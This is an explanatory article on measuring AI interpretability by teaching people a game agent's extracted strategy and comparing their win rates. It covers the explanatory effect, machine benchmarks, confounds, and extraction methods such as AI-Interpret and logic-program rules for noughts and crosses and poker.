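# Testing whether people can learn an AI agent's strategy, and what their win rates show about interpretability

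## What the test is and where the idea comes from

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. For systems that play games or plan a series of actions, one way to test it is to turn the system's way of playing into instructions, teach those instructions to people, and count how often they win. Researchers then offer the wins as evidence that people understood the strategy. The test has four steps:

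1. Extract a strategy, by describing how a skilled program plays in rules, a diagram or plain words.
2. Teach the description to people.
3. Let those people play against an AI opponent.
4. Compare their results with those of people who learned without the description.

An agent is a program that chooses actions in a game or task. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in every situation, and an episode is one complete game or run of a task. The source agent is the agent whose strategy the researchers extract and teach. The opponent is the agent the human plays against, which may or may not be the source agent. The extracted strategy is a description, usually simplified, of the source agent's policy that a person can use.

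As a hypothetical example, suppose the source agent is a neural network that has learned noughts and crosses by playing against itself. Researchers study its moves and condense them into a short list of instructions. A player following the list completes a line if possible, and otherwise blocks any line the opponent is about to complete. If there is nothing to complete or block, the player looks for a move that creates two pairs at once, where a pair is two of the player's own marks in a line whose third square is empty. If no such move exists, the player takes the centre, or a corner if the centre is taken.

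Suppose a player of noughts and crosses has crosses in the top-left corner and the centre, and the opponent has noughts in the top-middle and bottom-right squares. Neither side can complete a line yet. But a cross in the bottom-left corner makes pairs in the left-hand column and along a diagonal, and the opponent can block only one of them. Forty people study the instructions for ten minutes, hand back the sheet and play ten games each against a simple program that blocks lines when it can and otherwise moves at random. Forty others spend ten minutes looking through the network's games without instructions, then face the same program. If the taught group wins 60% of its games and the other group 45%, the researchers report a gain of 15 percentage points. The researchers could not use the source agent as the opponent if it played perfectly, because it would never lose and there would be no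 wins to count.

The instruction about pairs has a counterpart in a real program, MIPlain, which learns noughts and crosses directly as logical rules (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*). Its rule for winning in two moves is to play so that you have exactly two pairs and your opponent has none. The cross in the bottom-left corner meets that condition.

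### Why nobody can simply read a neural network's policy

In mathematical terms a policy is a function, π(a | s), that gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, set out the standard account. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic one spreads its choice over several. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a game-playing agent, searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

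J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

R is the reward at each time step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The formula has no term for whether a person could understand the result.

A network takes in numbers describing the situation, combines them with its parameters over many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a value for each action. The strategy is implicit in continuous parameters, as Ai and colleagues put it, rather than stored as a list of rules. Anyone with access to the network can print those parameters, but no single one means "block the line". Listing what the network does in every situation doesn't help much either. A full list is feasible for noughts and crosses, which has a few thousand positions. It is not feasible for the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, one of the test cases in *ReShap*, where the input is four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

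So researchers build a simpler model to stand in for the network. Qian and colleagues ran their trained agents for 1,000 episodes per game, recorded the action taken in every situation, and fitted simple models to the record, including a decision tree, which is a branching chart of questions that leads to an action. People can read such a chart, but it may not match the network's action in every situation, and it can still be hard to understand. Ai and colleagues recall that early programs for chess endgames produced decision trees so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

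### Learning a strategy and following it

People can follow an extracted strategy without learning it, just as a driver can follow a satnav across an unfamiliar city and be unable to repeat the journey the next day. Following a strategy means obeying a chart or list that stays in view, while learning it means using it from memory in situations that the teaching did not cover. In the invented experiment, the players handed back the sheet before they played. If they had kept it, the same win rate would have shown only that they could look things up.

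Studies often test only whether people can follow a policy. Qian and colleagues showed people situations from Atari games together with the extracted policy and asked which action the agent would take. An earlier study, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), gave 15 participants policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart and had them trace each policy to its decision. These tests are reasonable checks on a chart, since a sufficiently tangled one will fail them, but they do not measure whether anyone could act on the strategy after the chart is taken away.

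*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about learning, from an experiment with 1,155 people. Participants made ten moves through a network, and each move gained or lost them points, from −50 to +400. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people are reluctant to do, to reach the +400 moves. Of 600 participants in all-human groups, one discovered it. A machine player found it in under five minutes of training. In other groups, people could choose to learn from a machine in the previous "generation" of players. They watched its moves, copied them, solved the same networks themselves, and then solved new networks with no example to copy. In 9 of these 15 groups, people were still learning the strategy four generations after the last machine players.

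Every network was new, so memorising a route would not have helped. In each generation of the groups with machines, about 30% to 50% of people also described the strategy in their own words, compared with almost none in the all-human groups. At least half did not, so a good score is a poor guide to what a player could explain. The experiment resembles the four-step test, but people learned from raw moves instead of an extracted strategy, and they had no opponent.

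### Michie's three grades of machine learning

The idea of judging a machine by what people learn from it goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. In the 1960s he built MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, which Ai and colleagues count as the earliest reinforcement learning system. In 1988 he proposed three grades of machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines the weak grade as improving predictions with more data. Strong machine learning must also express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. Ultra-strong machine learning must also teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the training data alone.

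A neural network that wins more games the longer it trains is weak in this sense, however well it plays. A program counts as strong if it prints its rules, even if nobody can use them. Only the ultra-strong grade requires an experiment on people. Taught players must beat people who had the same examples and worked out what they could for themselves, not just novices who have studied nothing. Later work calls the difference in average performance between the taught and self-taught groups the explanatory effect.

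According to Muggleton and colleagues, nobody had documented an attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the thirty years after Michie proposed it, largely because there was no agreed way to measure whether a person had understood a set of rules. They borrowed a measure from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a set of rules as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases "after brief study and without further sight". This definition requires people to learn the rules, but in the first of their two experiments the rules appeared again on the page with the first question, so participants could follow them without having learned them.

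The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the relation "grandparent" as a property of invented chemicals. A learning program called Metagol worked out rules for it from a handful of examples, and the researchers asked 22 students to do the same. Thirteen tried, and one succeeded. The other 21 students averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after they had seen Metagol's rules. Some of that gain could be practice, since the same people took both tests. But a separate group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to work them out from the examples, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower, so the rules probably account for most of the gain. Muggleton and colleagues called this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The demonstration was limited, because the students already knew logic and Prolog,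 the programming language of the rules, and they were classifying chemicals rather than playing a game. Two years later, Ai and colleagues applied the method to games and found that a machine's explanations can also leave people worse off than learning alone.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) still used this criterion, including the condition "without further sight", in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. They taught people to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in a circuit, using one set of explanations written by language models of early 2025 and another written by experts. A panel of three language models, two of which had helped write the models' explanations, rated them above the hand-written templates of earlier studies, but these explanations gave people no advantage over self-learning. The experts' explanations, which were shorter, helped only learners who had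 started out stronger.

### Interpretability as simulatability

Michie's criterion concerns what people can do after the machine has taught them, but much of the later literature starts from what people can work out about the machine. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called this simulatability. In the strict sense, a model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and, given the input and the model's parameters, step through every calculation in reasonable time. The definition has hardly changed since, and Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, still ask whether a person can inspect the entire model and calculate its output.

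Lipton warned that a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be harder to understand than a small neural network. He also noted that a tree's size can be measured by the total number of boxes in it or by the number on the path to any one answer. The difference matters a lot for players, because following a balanced chart of 255 yes-or-no questions takes only eight questions per move, while learning it means remembering all 255.

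Researchers usually test whether people can predict what a model will do in new circumstances, which is a looser standard than Lipton's definition. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes this as the more common approach, and *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) calls it the most widely used test of its kind.

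Predicting an agent's moves and playing better don't always go together. Someone might predict every move of a bad noughts-and-crosses agent and lose by imitating it. Someone else might learn only the trick with two pairs and win more games without knowing how the agent opens. Some experiments therefore measure both. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), people used machine-made flowcharts to help them move a monkey up a tree and collect rewards. The researchers measured understanding by how many clicks matched the strategy. They recorded the expected score separately, because they did not know how much understanding a person needs before it improves their score.

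### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and describes three ways to evaluate it. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, such as diagnosing patients if they are doctors. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. One such task is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a proxy, such as the size of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this kind most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the type of model being evaluated.

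How the four-step test is classified depends on why someone runs it. If the aim is to help people play chess better, chess is the real task. If chess is a substitute for a more important decision, the same experiment uses a simplified task, and the researchers still have to argue that its results apply to that decision. For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommended using as a baseline how much people gain from explanations that other people wrote. A strategy test could easily adopt this baseline by comparing how much people gain from a chess program's advice and from a coach's.

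Only about 20% of projects that evaluate AI explanations use human subjects, according to an estimate cited in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) define their goal much as Michie would have, as strategies that a player can understand and that measurably improve the player's results. They note that researchers have paid far less attention to whether players understand such strategies than to the algorithms that produce them. They evaluate chess rules by measuring how closely the rules match beginners' moves, and leave the test with players to future work.

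## What a win rate can and cannot show

When researchers report that taught players won more games, they may be making any of five claims:

1. The extracted strategy is faithful, meaning that it picks the same actions as the source agent.
2. People understand it and can work out what it recommends in situations they have not seen before.
3. They remember it after the instructions are gone.
4. They can carry it out during a game, against an opponent who is trying to stop them.
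5. It helps them win.

Wins are direct evidence only for the last claim. If people won because they used the strategy, they must also have understood it and carried out at least part of it, and if they played without the instructions, they must have remembered that part too. But wins are no evidence that the strategy is faithful. Suppose the researchers in the noughts-and-crosses example misread the network and wrote a good list of instructions that the network does not follow. The players would win just as often but would have learned nothing true about the network. Researchers therefore need to measure fidelity separately, as the share of situations in which the extracted strategy gives the same action as the source agent.

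People can do worse with an accurate tip about the best strategy than with an inaccurate one. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), people ran a virtual kitchen. They gave chopping, cooking and plating jobs to workers with different skills, and tried to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds. Some players saw the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice", which is part of the best possible policy, and they did worse than players who had no tip. Others saw "Server should cook once", the tip that earlier players had recommended most often. This tip is wrong, because the best policy has the server cook twice, but the people who saw it did better than those without a tip. The plating tip applies late in the game, after the delays in cooking have already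 happened, whereas the cooking tip at least pushed people towards fixing those delays.

People can also have a good strategy in front of them and not use it. In *Departures From Sensible Play in Computer Blackjack*, university students played a simplified game with correct advice on the screen. The advice affected their play at first, but they eventually dropped it for riskier strategies. The researchers concluded that neither ignorance nor fatigue was the reason.

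Some people play well but cannot describe their strategy. *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (2021) found that players could not accurately state how much weight they gave to different factors in their play. Ai and colleagues asked people to write down the strategy behind some of their moves in a disguised version of noughts and crosses. For positions that take three moves to win, nobody gave a good description, although 48% to 74% of the moves they were asked to explain were correct, depending on the group. A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that a player could not use the strategy.

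### The explanatory effect

Researchers can write Michie's criterion for ultra-strong machine learning as a subtraction:

E = (mean performance of people taught by the machine) − (mean performance of people who learned alone)

E is the explanatory effect, measured by giving both groups the same test. Ai and colleagues call an explanation beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if it is below zero. In the invented noughts-and-crosses experiment, E is the gain of 15 percentage points.

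Ai, Langer and colleagues add that researchers should randomly assign people to groups of similar and sufficient size. They treat both a positive E and appropriate statistical tests as necessary for ultra-strong machine learning. The tests matter because a useless explanation will produce a positive difference about half the time by chance.

A raw win rate differs from E because it includes wins the players would have had without the machine. The kitchen game shows how misleading the raw figure can be, although it concerns the share of people who played a perfect final round rather than the share who won. In the easier version, 35% of people who saw the algorithm's best tip played a perfect final round, compared with 24% of those who had no tip, so the tip accounts for about 11 percentage points. In the harder version, the figure was only 19% with the tip, but it was below 1% without it,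 so the tip accounts for nearly all of the 19%. The tip stayed on the screen during play, so these numbers measure how well people could use it, not whether they remembered it.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) list the same problem as a drawback of judging explanations by task scores. They write that a good score "can be achieved without an explanation" and recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanation.

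E measures how much the teaching helped on average, but not how it helped. E could be positive because players learned the whole strategy, because they learned one useful trick from it, or because the explanation only encouraged them to think harder. E also depends on the opponent. If the opponent is so weak that both groups win nearly every game, E will be close to zero however much the taught group has learned.

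### The machine benchmark

Before blaming players for a low win rate, researchers need to know how often the extracted strategy wins when followed without error. They can measure this win rate, called the machine benchmark, by writing a program that carries out the strategy and playing it against the same opponent.

The benchmark is often lower than the source agent's win rate, because simplifying a policy usually weakens it. Suppose the source agent beats the opponent in 95% of games and the program that follows the extracted strategy wins 80%. The extraction lost 15 percentage points, and teaching the same strategy better will not recover them. A player who wins 78% has done almost as well as the instructions allow.

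Simplifying a strategy weakens it more in some games than in others. de Mesentier Silva, Isaksen and colleagues (2016), in *Generating heuristics for novice players*, used several search methods to find short lists of blackjack rules that beginners could understand and carry out. According to *The Many AI Challenges of Hearthstone* (2019), as few as five rules were enough for almost optimal play. Similar work on Texas Hold'em poker produced simple rules for playing at novice level or better. Someone who learned those poker rules perfectly could still lose most games against a strong opponent, and a researcher without a benchmark might conclude that the person had understood nothing.

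An extracted strategy's fidelity to the source agent does not determine how often it wins. A strategy could agree with the agent on 95% of moves and still lose most games if the other 5% decide them. Another could agree on 70% of moves and win almost as often as the agent if the disagreements are between equally good options.

### A simple model of the win rate

With the benchmark in hand, it is tempting to work backwards from a player's win rate to how often the player used the strategy. The following model is an illustration and not a published result. It assumes that in each game the player either follows the extracted strategy perfectly from start to finish or ignores it and plays as an untaught person would. Then

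w = q·v_S + (1 − q)·v_0

Here w is the player's win rate and q is the share of games in which the player follows the strategy. The machine benchmark is v_S, and v_0 is the win rate of unaided play, which is how people play when nobody has taught them the strategy. Rearranging gives

q = (w − v_0) / (v_S − v_0)

If the benchmark win rate is 0.8, the unaided win rate is 0.3 and the player's win rate is 0.55, then q = (0.55 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. On these assumptions, the player followed the strategy in half of the games.

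The calculation fails when v_S and v_0 are close. If both are 0.5, every value of q gives a win rate of 0.5, so the win rate gives no information about q. If they are 0.52 and 0.48, always following the strategy changes the win rate by only four percentage points compared with never following it. Over 100 games, chance typically moves a win rate by about five points in either direction. The resulting error in q is those five points divided by the gap between v_S and v_0. This error is a tolerable 0.1 when the gap is 0.5, but it rises to 1.25 when the gap is 0.04, which is more than q's full range of 0 to 1.

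Real blackjack comes close to this situation. Carlin and Robinson (2009), in *Fear and loathing in Las Vegas*, analysed more than 4,300 hands that an optical system recorded at a casino table. They compared each hand with the Basic Strategy, the published best way to play without keeping track of the cards already dealt. Among hands that were neither tied nor split in two, those that followed the strategy won 48.1% of the time and those that departed from it won 36.6%. Players departed from it in only about one hand in ten, so the win rate over all these hands was 47.0%, about one point below the rate for hands played correctly. Chance typically moves the win rate in a sample of 4,000 hands by about 0.8 points, so it would be very hard to tell this table from one where nobody made a mistake using wins alone.

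The 11.5-point gap between the two kinds of hand probably also overstates how much a mistake lowers the chance of winning. Carlin and Robinson could not follow individual players, so they compared hands. Almost anyone will correctly stand on a total of 20, which usually wins. Of the 423 hands with mistakes, 122 were totals of 13 to 16 without an ace that could count as 11, and such hands often lose whatever the player does. Since people can make easy choices like standing on 20 without knowing the Basic Strategy, a hand that matches it does not prove that the player had learned it.

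The blackjack figures also show why a win rate needs a benchmark. Someone who plays the Basic Strategy perfectly still wins fewer than half of the hands that do not end in a tie.

### How small errors hide good understanding

The model assumes that people who try to follow the strategy succeed. In practice they may know exactly what to do and still slip. Suppose that a plan has ten critical moves, that all of them must be right for it to work, and that the player gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the plan survives in 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 of games. If the player falls back to unaided play in the rest, then

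w = 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.3 ≈ 0.47

This player tried to follow the strategy in every game and got nine out of ten critical moves right. But anyone who put the win rate of 0.47 into the earlier formula would conclude that the player had followed the strategy in only about a third of games. A player can therefore understand a strategy well and still have a poor win rate. The win rate would rise to 0.60 with 95% accuracy per move, and to 0.75 with 99%. It would also rise, to 0.66, if accuracy stayed at 90% but each game had three critical moves instead of ten.

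Many games are more forgiving than this because a player can often recover from a mistake, but in others, someone who abandons a plan halfway may be worse off than if they had never started it. Bastani and colleagues point out that a tip takes people into new situations, where they must also learn to act well. Even someone who follows a correct tip perfectly can end up with a worse result if they make poor decisions afterwards.

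Learning to use a strategy can also take longer than understanding it. In the harder kitchen game, the algorithm's best tip was "Server should cook twice", which seemed unreasonable to people who had just seen how slowly the server cooks. Fewer people followed it than followed the wrong tip to have the server cook once, but the number who followed the best tip more than doubled over four rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), quotes the players' comments. One wrote, "I couldn't figure out how to incorporate it successfully." Others ignored the tip at first, tried it when they got into trouble, and did better. A study that stopped after one round would have underestimated how much the tip could help.

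Errors, forgetting and practice can all produce the same win rate. The table shows four imaginary players who each win 55% of their games. As before, the benchmark is 0.8 and unaided play starts at 0.3.

| What the player does | Why the win rate is 55% |
|---|---|
| Follows the strategy perfectly in half of the games and ignores it in the others | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 |
| Tries to follow it in every game, but gets each of ten critical moves right only 93.3% of the time | The plan survives in half of the games, so the sum is the same |
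| Remembers only part of it, and follows that part perfectly in every game | A program that followed the same part would also win 55% |
| Ignores it completely | Practice has raised the player's unaided win rate from 30% to 55% |

The last player has learned nothing from the machine. Researchers have to look at the players' moves to tell them apart. They can start with adherence, or how often a player's actions match the extracted strategy. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, flowcharts brought people's choices closer to the extracted rules, and their decisions improved. The two results together are better evidence than either alone.

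### Playing against the source agent

Researchers sometimes have people play against the same agent whose strategy they are trying to learn. In a symmetric game, the two sides differ only in who moves first, and alternating sides cancels that advantage. A person who imitated the agent perfectly would then score 50% against it on average, counting a draw as half a win.

Suppose the agent scores 60% against a copy of itself when it moves first, so the copy, moving second, scores 40%. A perfect imitator playing the agent would also score 60% when moving first and 40% when moving second. If it moves first in half of the games, it averages 50%, however well the agent plays. If the agent chooses some moves at random, the imitator has to randomise in the same way.

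So a player who scores 70% over many games is doing something other than imitating the agent. The player may be better at the game or have found a weakness in the agent, as people have done with very strong Go programs. Finding a weakness can take knowledge of how the agent behaves, but it is different from learning to play like the agent.

Players who learn a simplified strategy should usually expect to score less than 50% against the source agent. If a program that follows the extracted strategy scores 35%, a person who also scores 35% may have learned everything in the instructions. If people who learned alone score 10%, the explanatory effect is 25 points, even though the taught players lose most of their games.

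A score of 50% does not prove imitation either, because an equally strong player with a completely different style would get the same result. In some games, any player would get it, whatever their strategy. In penny-matching, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The equilibrium strategy is to choose at random with equal odds. Every way of playing against it breaks even on average, including always picking heads. When an AI player used this strategy in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), its total payoff stayed close to zero. A second version, which tried to predict people's choices, finished ahead of 90% of the 30 volunteers after 150 rounds. The even scores against the equilibrium player would not reveal whether a person had learned its strategy.

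### Other explanations for a win

Taught players may win for reasons that have little to do with learning the strategy. Each of the six explanations below predicts something that researchers can check.

| Explanation | Observation that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Prior skill: the players were already good | Randomly assigned groups score about the same before teaching, and the taught group then pulls ahead |
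| Practice: playing the game made them better | People who learned alone, with the same time and the same number of games, improve less |
| Luck | The difference persists over so many players and games that chance would rarely produce it |
| A weak opponent | Untaught people rarely beat the same opponent |
| Another strategy | The players' moves match the extracted strategy in situations where other good strategies would choose differently |
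| Obedience without understanding | The players keep winning in new situations after the researchers take the instructions away |

Ai and colleagues first taught people ordinary noughts and crosses. In three trials they found no consistent effect from the explanations, partly because many adults already played well and had little room to improve. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The structure is identical to noughts and crosses, but the board has no lines, so people are less likely to recall what they know. Each person answered 15 questions before the training and 15 afterwards, using rotated and flipped versions of the same positions. The group that learned alone took the same tests, to control for the effect of practice.

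Practice alone can improve people's play a lot in a short time. In the harder kitchen game, people without a tip took four rounds to reach the level that people with the algorithm's tip reached in their first. A study that compared only the taught group's first and last rounds would have credited the tip with some of the improvement that came from practice.

Luck matters most when each person plays only a few games. A player with an even chance of winning each game will win at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time. Confidence intervals show how large a difference chance could plausibly produce, but they must account for dependence between games played by the same person.

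*RuleSmith* (2026), which describes a system that uses language-model agents to balance the rules of a strategy game, gives an example of a weak opponent. People won 91.7% of 60 games against agents running a small model and 80.0% of 60 against agents running a larger one. The players had not been taught an extracted strategy. If they had, the same scores would have looked like an impressive success. The three players were also authors of the paper, so they knew the game well, and their results do not show how often newcomers would win.

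Players can also win with a strategy that nobody taught them, which may work only against a particular program. *Graph Ramsey games* describes a program for a game in which the player who completes a triangle in their own colour loses. If the program did not learn from its games, a person who found a winning sequence of moves could keep repeating it, restarting the game whenever the program's random choices disrupted the sequence. Ten such wins would be evidence of only one winning sequence. The designers made the program learn from past games, which made repeated wins unlikely. Researchers can also start games from different positions and count the games that players abandon.

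Players who start from the taught strategy and build on it are harder to classify. People who saw the kitchen algorithm's best tip also began to use other parts of the best policy, such as having the server chop once, which no tip had mentioned. The tip was partly responsible for this, because people in the other groups did not make the same progress. But a higher score for these players also partly reflects what they worked out for themselves, so it doesn't measure only how well they understood the tip.

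When a machine is right, it is hard to tell whether people are simply obeying it. In *What can AI do for me* (2018), people answered quiz questions that appeared word by word, with a computer teammate that could explain its guesses. Novices waited much longer than experts to answer when they saw no explanations, but with explanations they answered at about the same point as experts, though still less accurately. The researchers thought the novices trusted the teammate too much and played too aggressively for their skill level.

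Taking the instructions away is the simplest check on obedience, but it cannot be used in studies where people receive help during play. For those studies, Gyevnar and Towers suggest a comparison group that is told the agent's next action but not the reasons for it. If that group wins as often as the people who also see the reasons, the extra wins came from knowing the agent's moves rather than from the explanations.

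## Turning an agent's policy into instructions a person can use

How much an extracted strategy loses compared with its source agent depends on how researchers made it. Some researchers fit a simpler description to a finished policy's decisions. Others train a program whose policy people can read from the start, so there is nothing to extract. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 34 works that take the first approach and 54 that take the second. Together, these are the most common way to explain the policies of reinforcement learning agents.

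### AI-Interpret, step by step

Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder introduced an algorithm called AI-Interpret in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*. In the study, people help a monkey climb a tree with three branches. Each branch has a lower and a middle node and then forks into two top nodes, so there are 12 nodes with hidden rewards and six routes to the top. A player can pay $1 to reveal the reward at any node, and can stop at any time and send the monkey up the best route found so far. A policy for this game specifies which node to reveal next and when to stop.

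The researchers made three versions of the game. In the first, the rewards grow from 2 or 4 points at the bottom to 24 or 48 at the top. In the second they shrink by the same amounts, and in the third every node holds 5 or 10 points. Any reward can be positive or negative. Even this small game has more than 16 million possible states of knowledge, which is far too many to list for a player. The researchers calculated the optimal policy for each version and then ran AI-Interpret on it:

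1. **Record demonstrations.** They ran the optimal policy for 64 episodes and recorded every decision, along with what the policy had revealed by then.
2. **Describe the decisions.** They wrote 41 basic building blocks and a grammar that combined them into 14,206 predicates, which are statements that are either true or false of a possible click. One predicate is true if the node is on the highest level among those still hidden. Each decision becomes a row of 14,206 ones and zeros.
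3. **Cluster them.** The algorithm groups decisions with similar rows, into 18 or 23 clusters depending on the version, and ignores any cluster with less than 2.5% of the demonstrations.
4. **Score the clusters.** A cluster's score is the probability of the best formula for it, given the decisions in the cluster, multiplied by the cluster's share of all the demonstrations. Small clusters and clusters that are hard to describe get low scores.
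5. **Search for a short formula.** The algorithm looks for a formula that is true of the clicks the policy made and false of worse ones. The formula is a list of alternatives, each with at most five conditions joined by "and". If several formulas earn about the same, the algorithm takes the one with the fewest predicates.
6. **Test the formula.** A program plays 100,000 episodes, choosing at random among the clicks that the formula allows. If it earns at least about 70% of the optimal policy's return, the algorithm stops.
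7. **Drop a cluster.** Otherwise, the algorithm removes the cluster with the lowest score and goes back to step 5.

The researchers repeated this with four different numbers of clusters and kept the decision tree with the fewest boxes. They then translated its predicates into questions by hand. For example, "is previous observed max" became "Was the previously observed value a 48?" They changed the wording after people in pilot experiments commented on it.

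AI-Interpret succeeds because it drops the right recorded decisions. The researchers compared it with the formula-finding method it is built on, which has to explain every decision, and with a variant that drops decisions at random. In 120 runs each, the basic method found a formula 26 times, the random variant 40 times and AI-Interpret every time. On average, AI-Interpret's final formulas were based on 59% of the recorded decisions.

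The flowcharts are awkward to use because they do not show what to do next. A player has to pick a node, answer the questions about it, and start again with another node if the answer is "Don't click it". In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022) call this tedious and describe an algorithm that turns the same formulas into step-by-step instructions in ordinary language. Researchers still have to supply a dictionary that links each predicate to something in the task. For a game like chess, they might have to invent new predicates first.

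### What the simplification cost

When the largest rewards are at the top, players following the flowchart reveal top nodes until they find a 48, then stop. When the largest rewards are at the bottom, they reveal all three bottom nodes and then move. With equal rewards, they reveal bottom or middle nodes on the most promising route until they find a 10, then reveal the two top nodes above it. If the best route now passes through the 10, they stop. Otherwise, they go back to the lower nodes.

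A program that followed these instructions without error earned less than the optimal policy in every version:

| Version | Optimal policy (points per episode) | Simplified strategy (points per episode) | Loss | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rewards at the top | 39.97 | 39.17 | 0.80 | 98.0% |
| Largest rewards at the bottom | 30.14 | 28.47 | 1.67 | 94.5% |
| Equal rewards | 9.33 | 7.03 | 2.30 | 75.3% |

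The first two simplified strategies performed almost as well as the originals. The paper says the same of the third, but that strategy lost a quarter of the return and passed the algorithm's test only because the researchers had set the threshold at 70%.

These percentages are meaningful because a player who reveals nothing earns zero on average, so the return measures the value of planning. If every player also received 100 points for turning up, the third strategy would earn 107.03 points against 109.33, and the same loss would be about 2%. A report of a retained share should therefore include what a player with no strategy would earn.

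### Rules learned as logic programs

Another way to avoid these losses is to have the agent learn rules from the start. *Can Meta-Interpretive Learning outperform Deep Reinforcement Learning of Evaluable Game strategies?* (Hocquette and Muggleton, 2019) describes MIGO, which learns a strategy for noughts and crosses in the form of a logic program. The researchers gave it only what a beginner knows, which is what moves are legal and what won and drawn boards look like.

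MIGO plays against a perfect opponent. It could never win from an empty board, so each game starts after both sides have made one move. There are 12 such positions, not counting rotations and reflections, and MIGO can win from seven of them. If it wins, every move it made must have been correct, because a perfect opponent would never have let it recover from a mistake. MIGO can therefore use every move from a game it wins as an example of good play. It first learns a rule for winning in one move, then uses that rule to build another for winning in two.

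In words, the rule for winning in two moves is to make a move after which your opponent cannot win immediately and cannot stop you from winning on your next turn. This rule is easy to understand but laborious to apply. The position described earlier, with crosses in the top-left corner and the centre and noughts in the top-middle and bottom-right squares, has five empty squares. A player who checked every possibility would consider five moves, four replies to each move, and three follow-ups to each reply, which makes 60 sequences.

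MIPlain, Ai and colleagues' variant of MIGO, has one extra predicate, which counts a player's pairs. Its rule is to leave yourself exactly two pairs and your opponent none. An opponent with no pairs cannot win on the next move and can block only one of your two, so you don't have to search ahead. You only have to count the pairs on each of the five boards that could result from your next move. In this position, the rule allows the middle-left square as well as the bottom-left corner.

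The rule for winning in three moves still requires the player to search a little. The player makes a single pair, which the opponent has to block, and must check that the two-move rule will work after the block.

MIGO's and MIPlain's two-move rules pick out winning moves in the same position, but MIGO's takes far more work to use. Measuring how well a strategy plays would not reveal this difference. The drawback of MIPlain's rule is that it relies on the idea of a pair, which the researchers had to supply and which makes sense only in games about completing lines. MIGO's rule contains nothing specific to noughts and crosses, and Hocquette and Muggleton found that what MIGO learned there helped it learn Hexapawn, a small game played with pawns, and vice versa.

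If an agent's policy is already a set of rules, researchers can extract it without losing anything, though they can still make mistakes when translating the rules into English. However, MIGO's method of labelling moves depends on a perfect opponent, which is easy to program for noughts and crosses but not for most games that people find interesting.

### Poker rules from equilibrium strategies

Poker programs usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The strategy for one simple form of Texas hold'em took up about 6 terabytes. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, looked instead for rules that a person could remember.

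They used a toy game with ten cards. Each player gets one card, the first player bets between nothing and $3, and the second player calls or folds. The best bet depends on which cards each player is likely to hold, so Ganzfried and Yusuf generated 100,000 versions of the game with different probabilities and calculated an equilibrium for each. They fitted decision trees to these solutions and read two rules off a tree four questions deep:

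- If your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the hands your opponent might hold, bet nothing or almost nothing.
- If your hand beats 95% of them, and at least 10% of your opponent's possible hands are strong, bet everything.

They also considered having people memorise a few solved games and use the solution to whichever was most similar to the new game. They preferred rules, partly because they doubted whether using memorised solutions would count as "understanding" rather than "memorizing".

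Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, dealt with the other side of the game, which is how often to call a bet. Many good players use the minimum defence frequency (MDF). If the pot is P and the opponent bets b,

MDF = P / (P + b)

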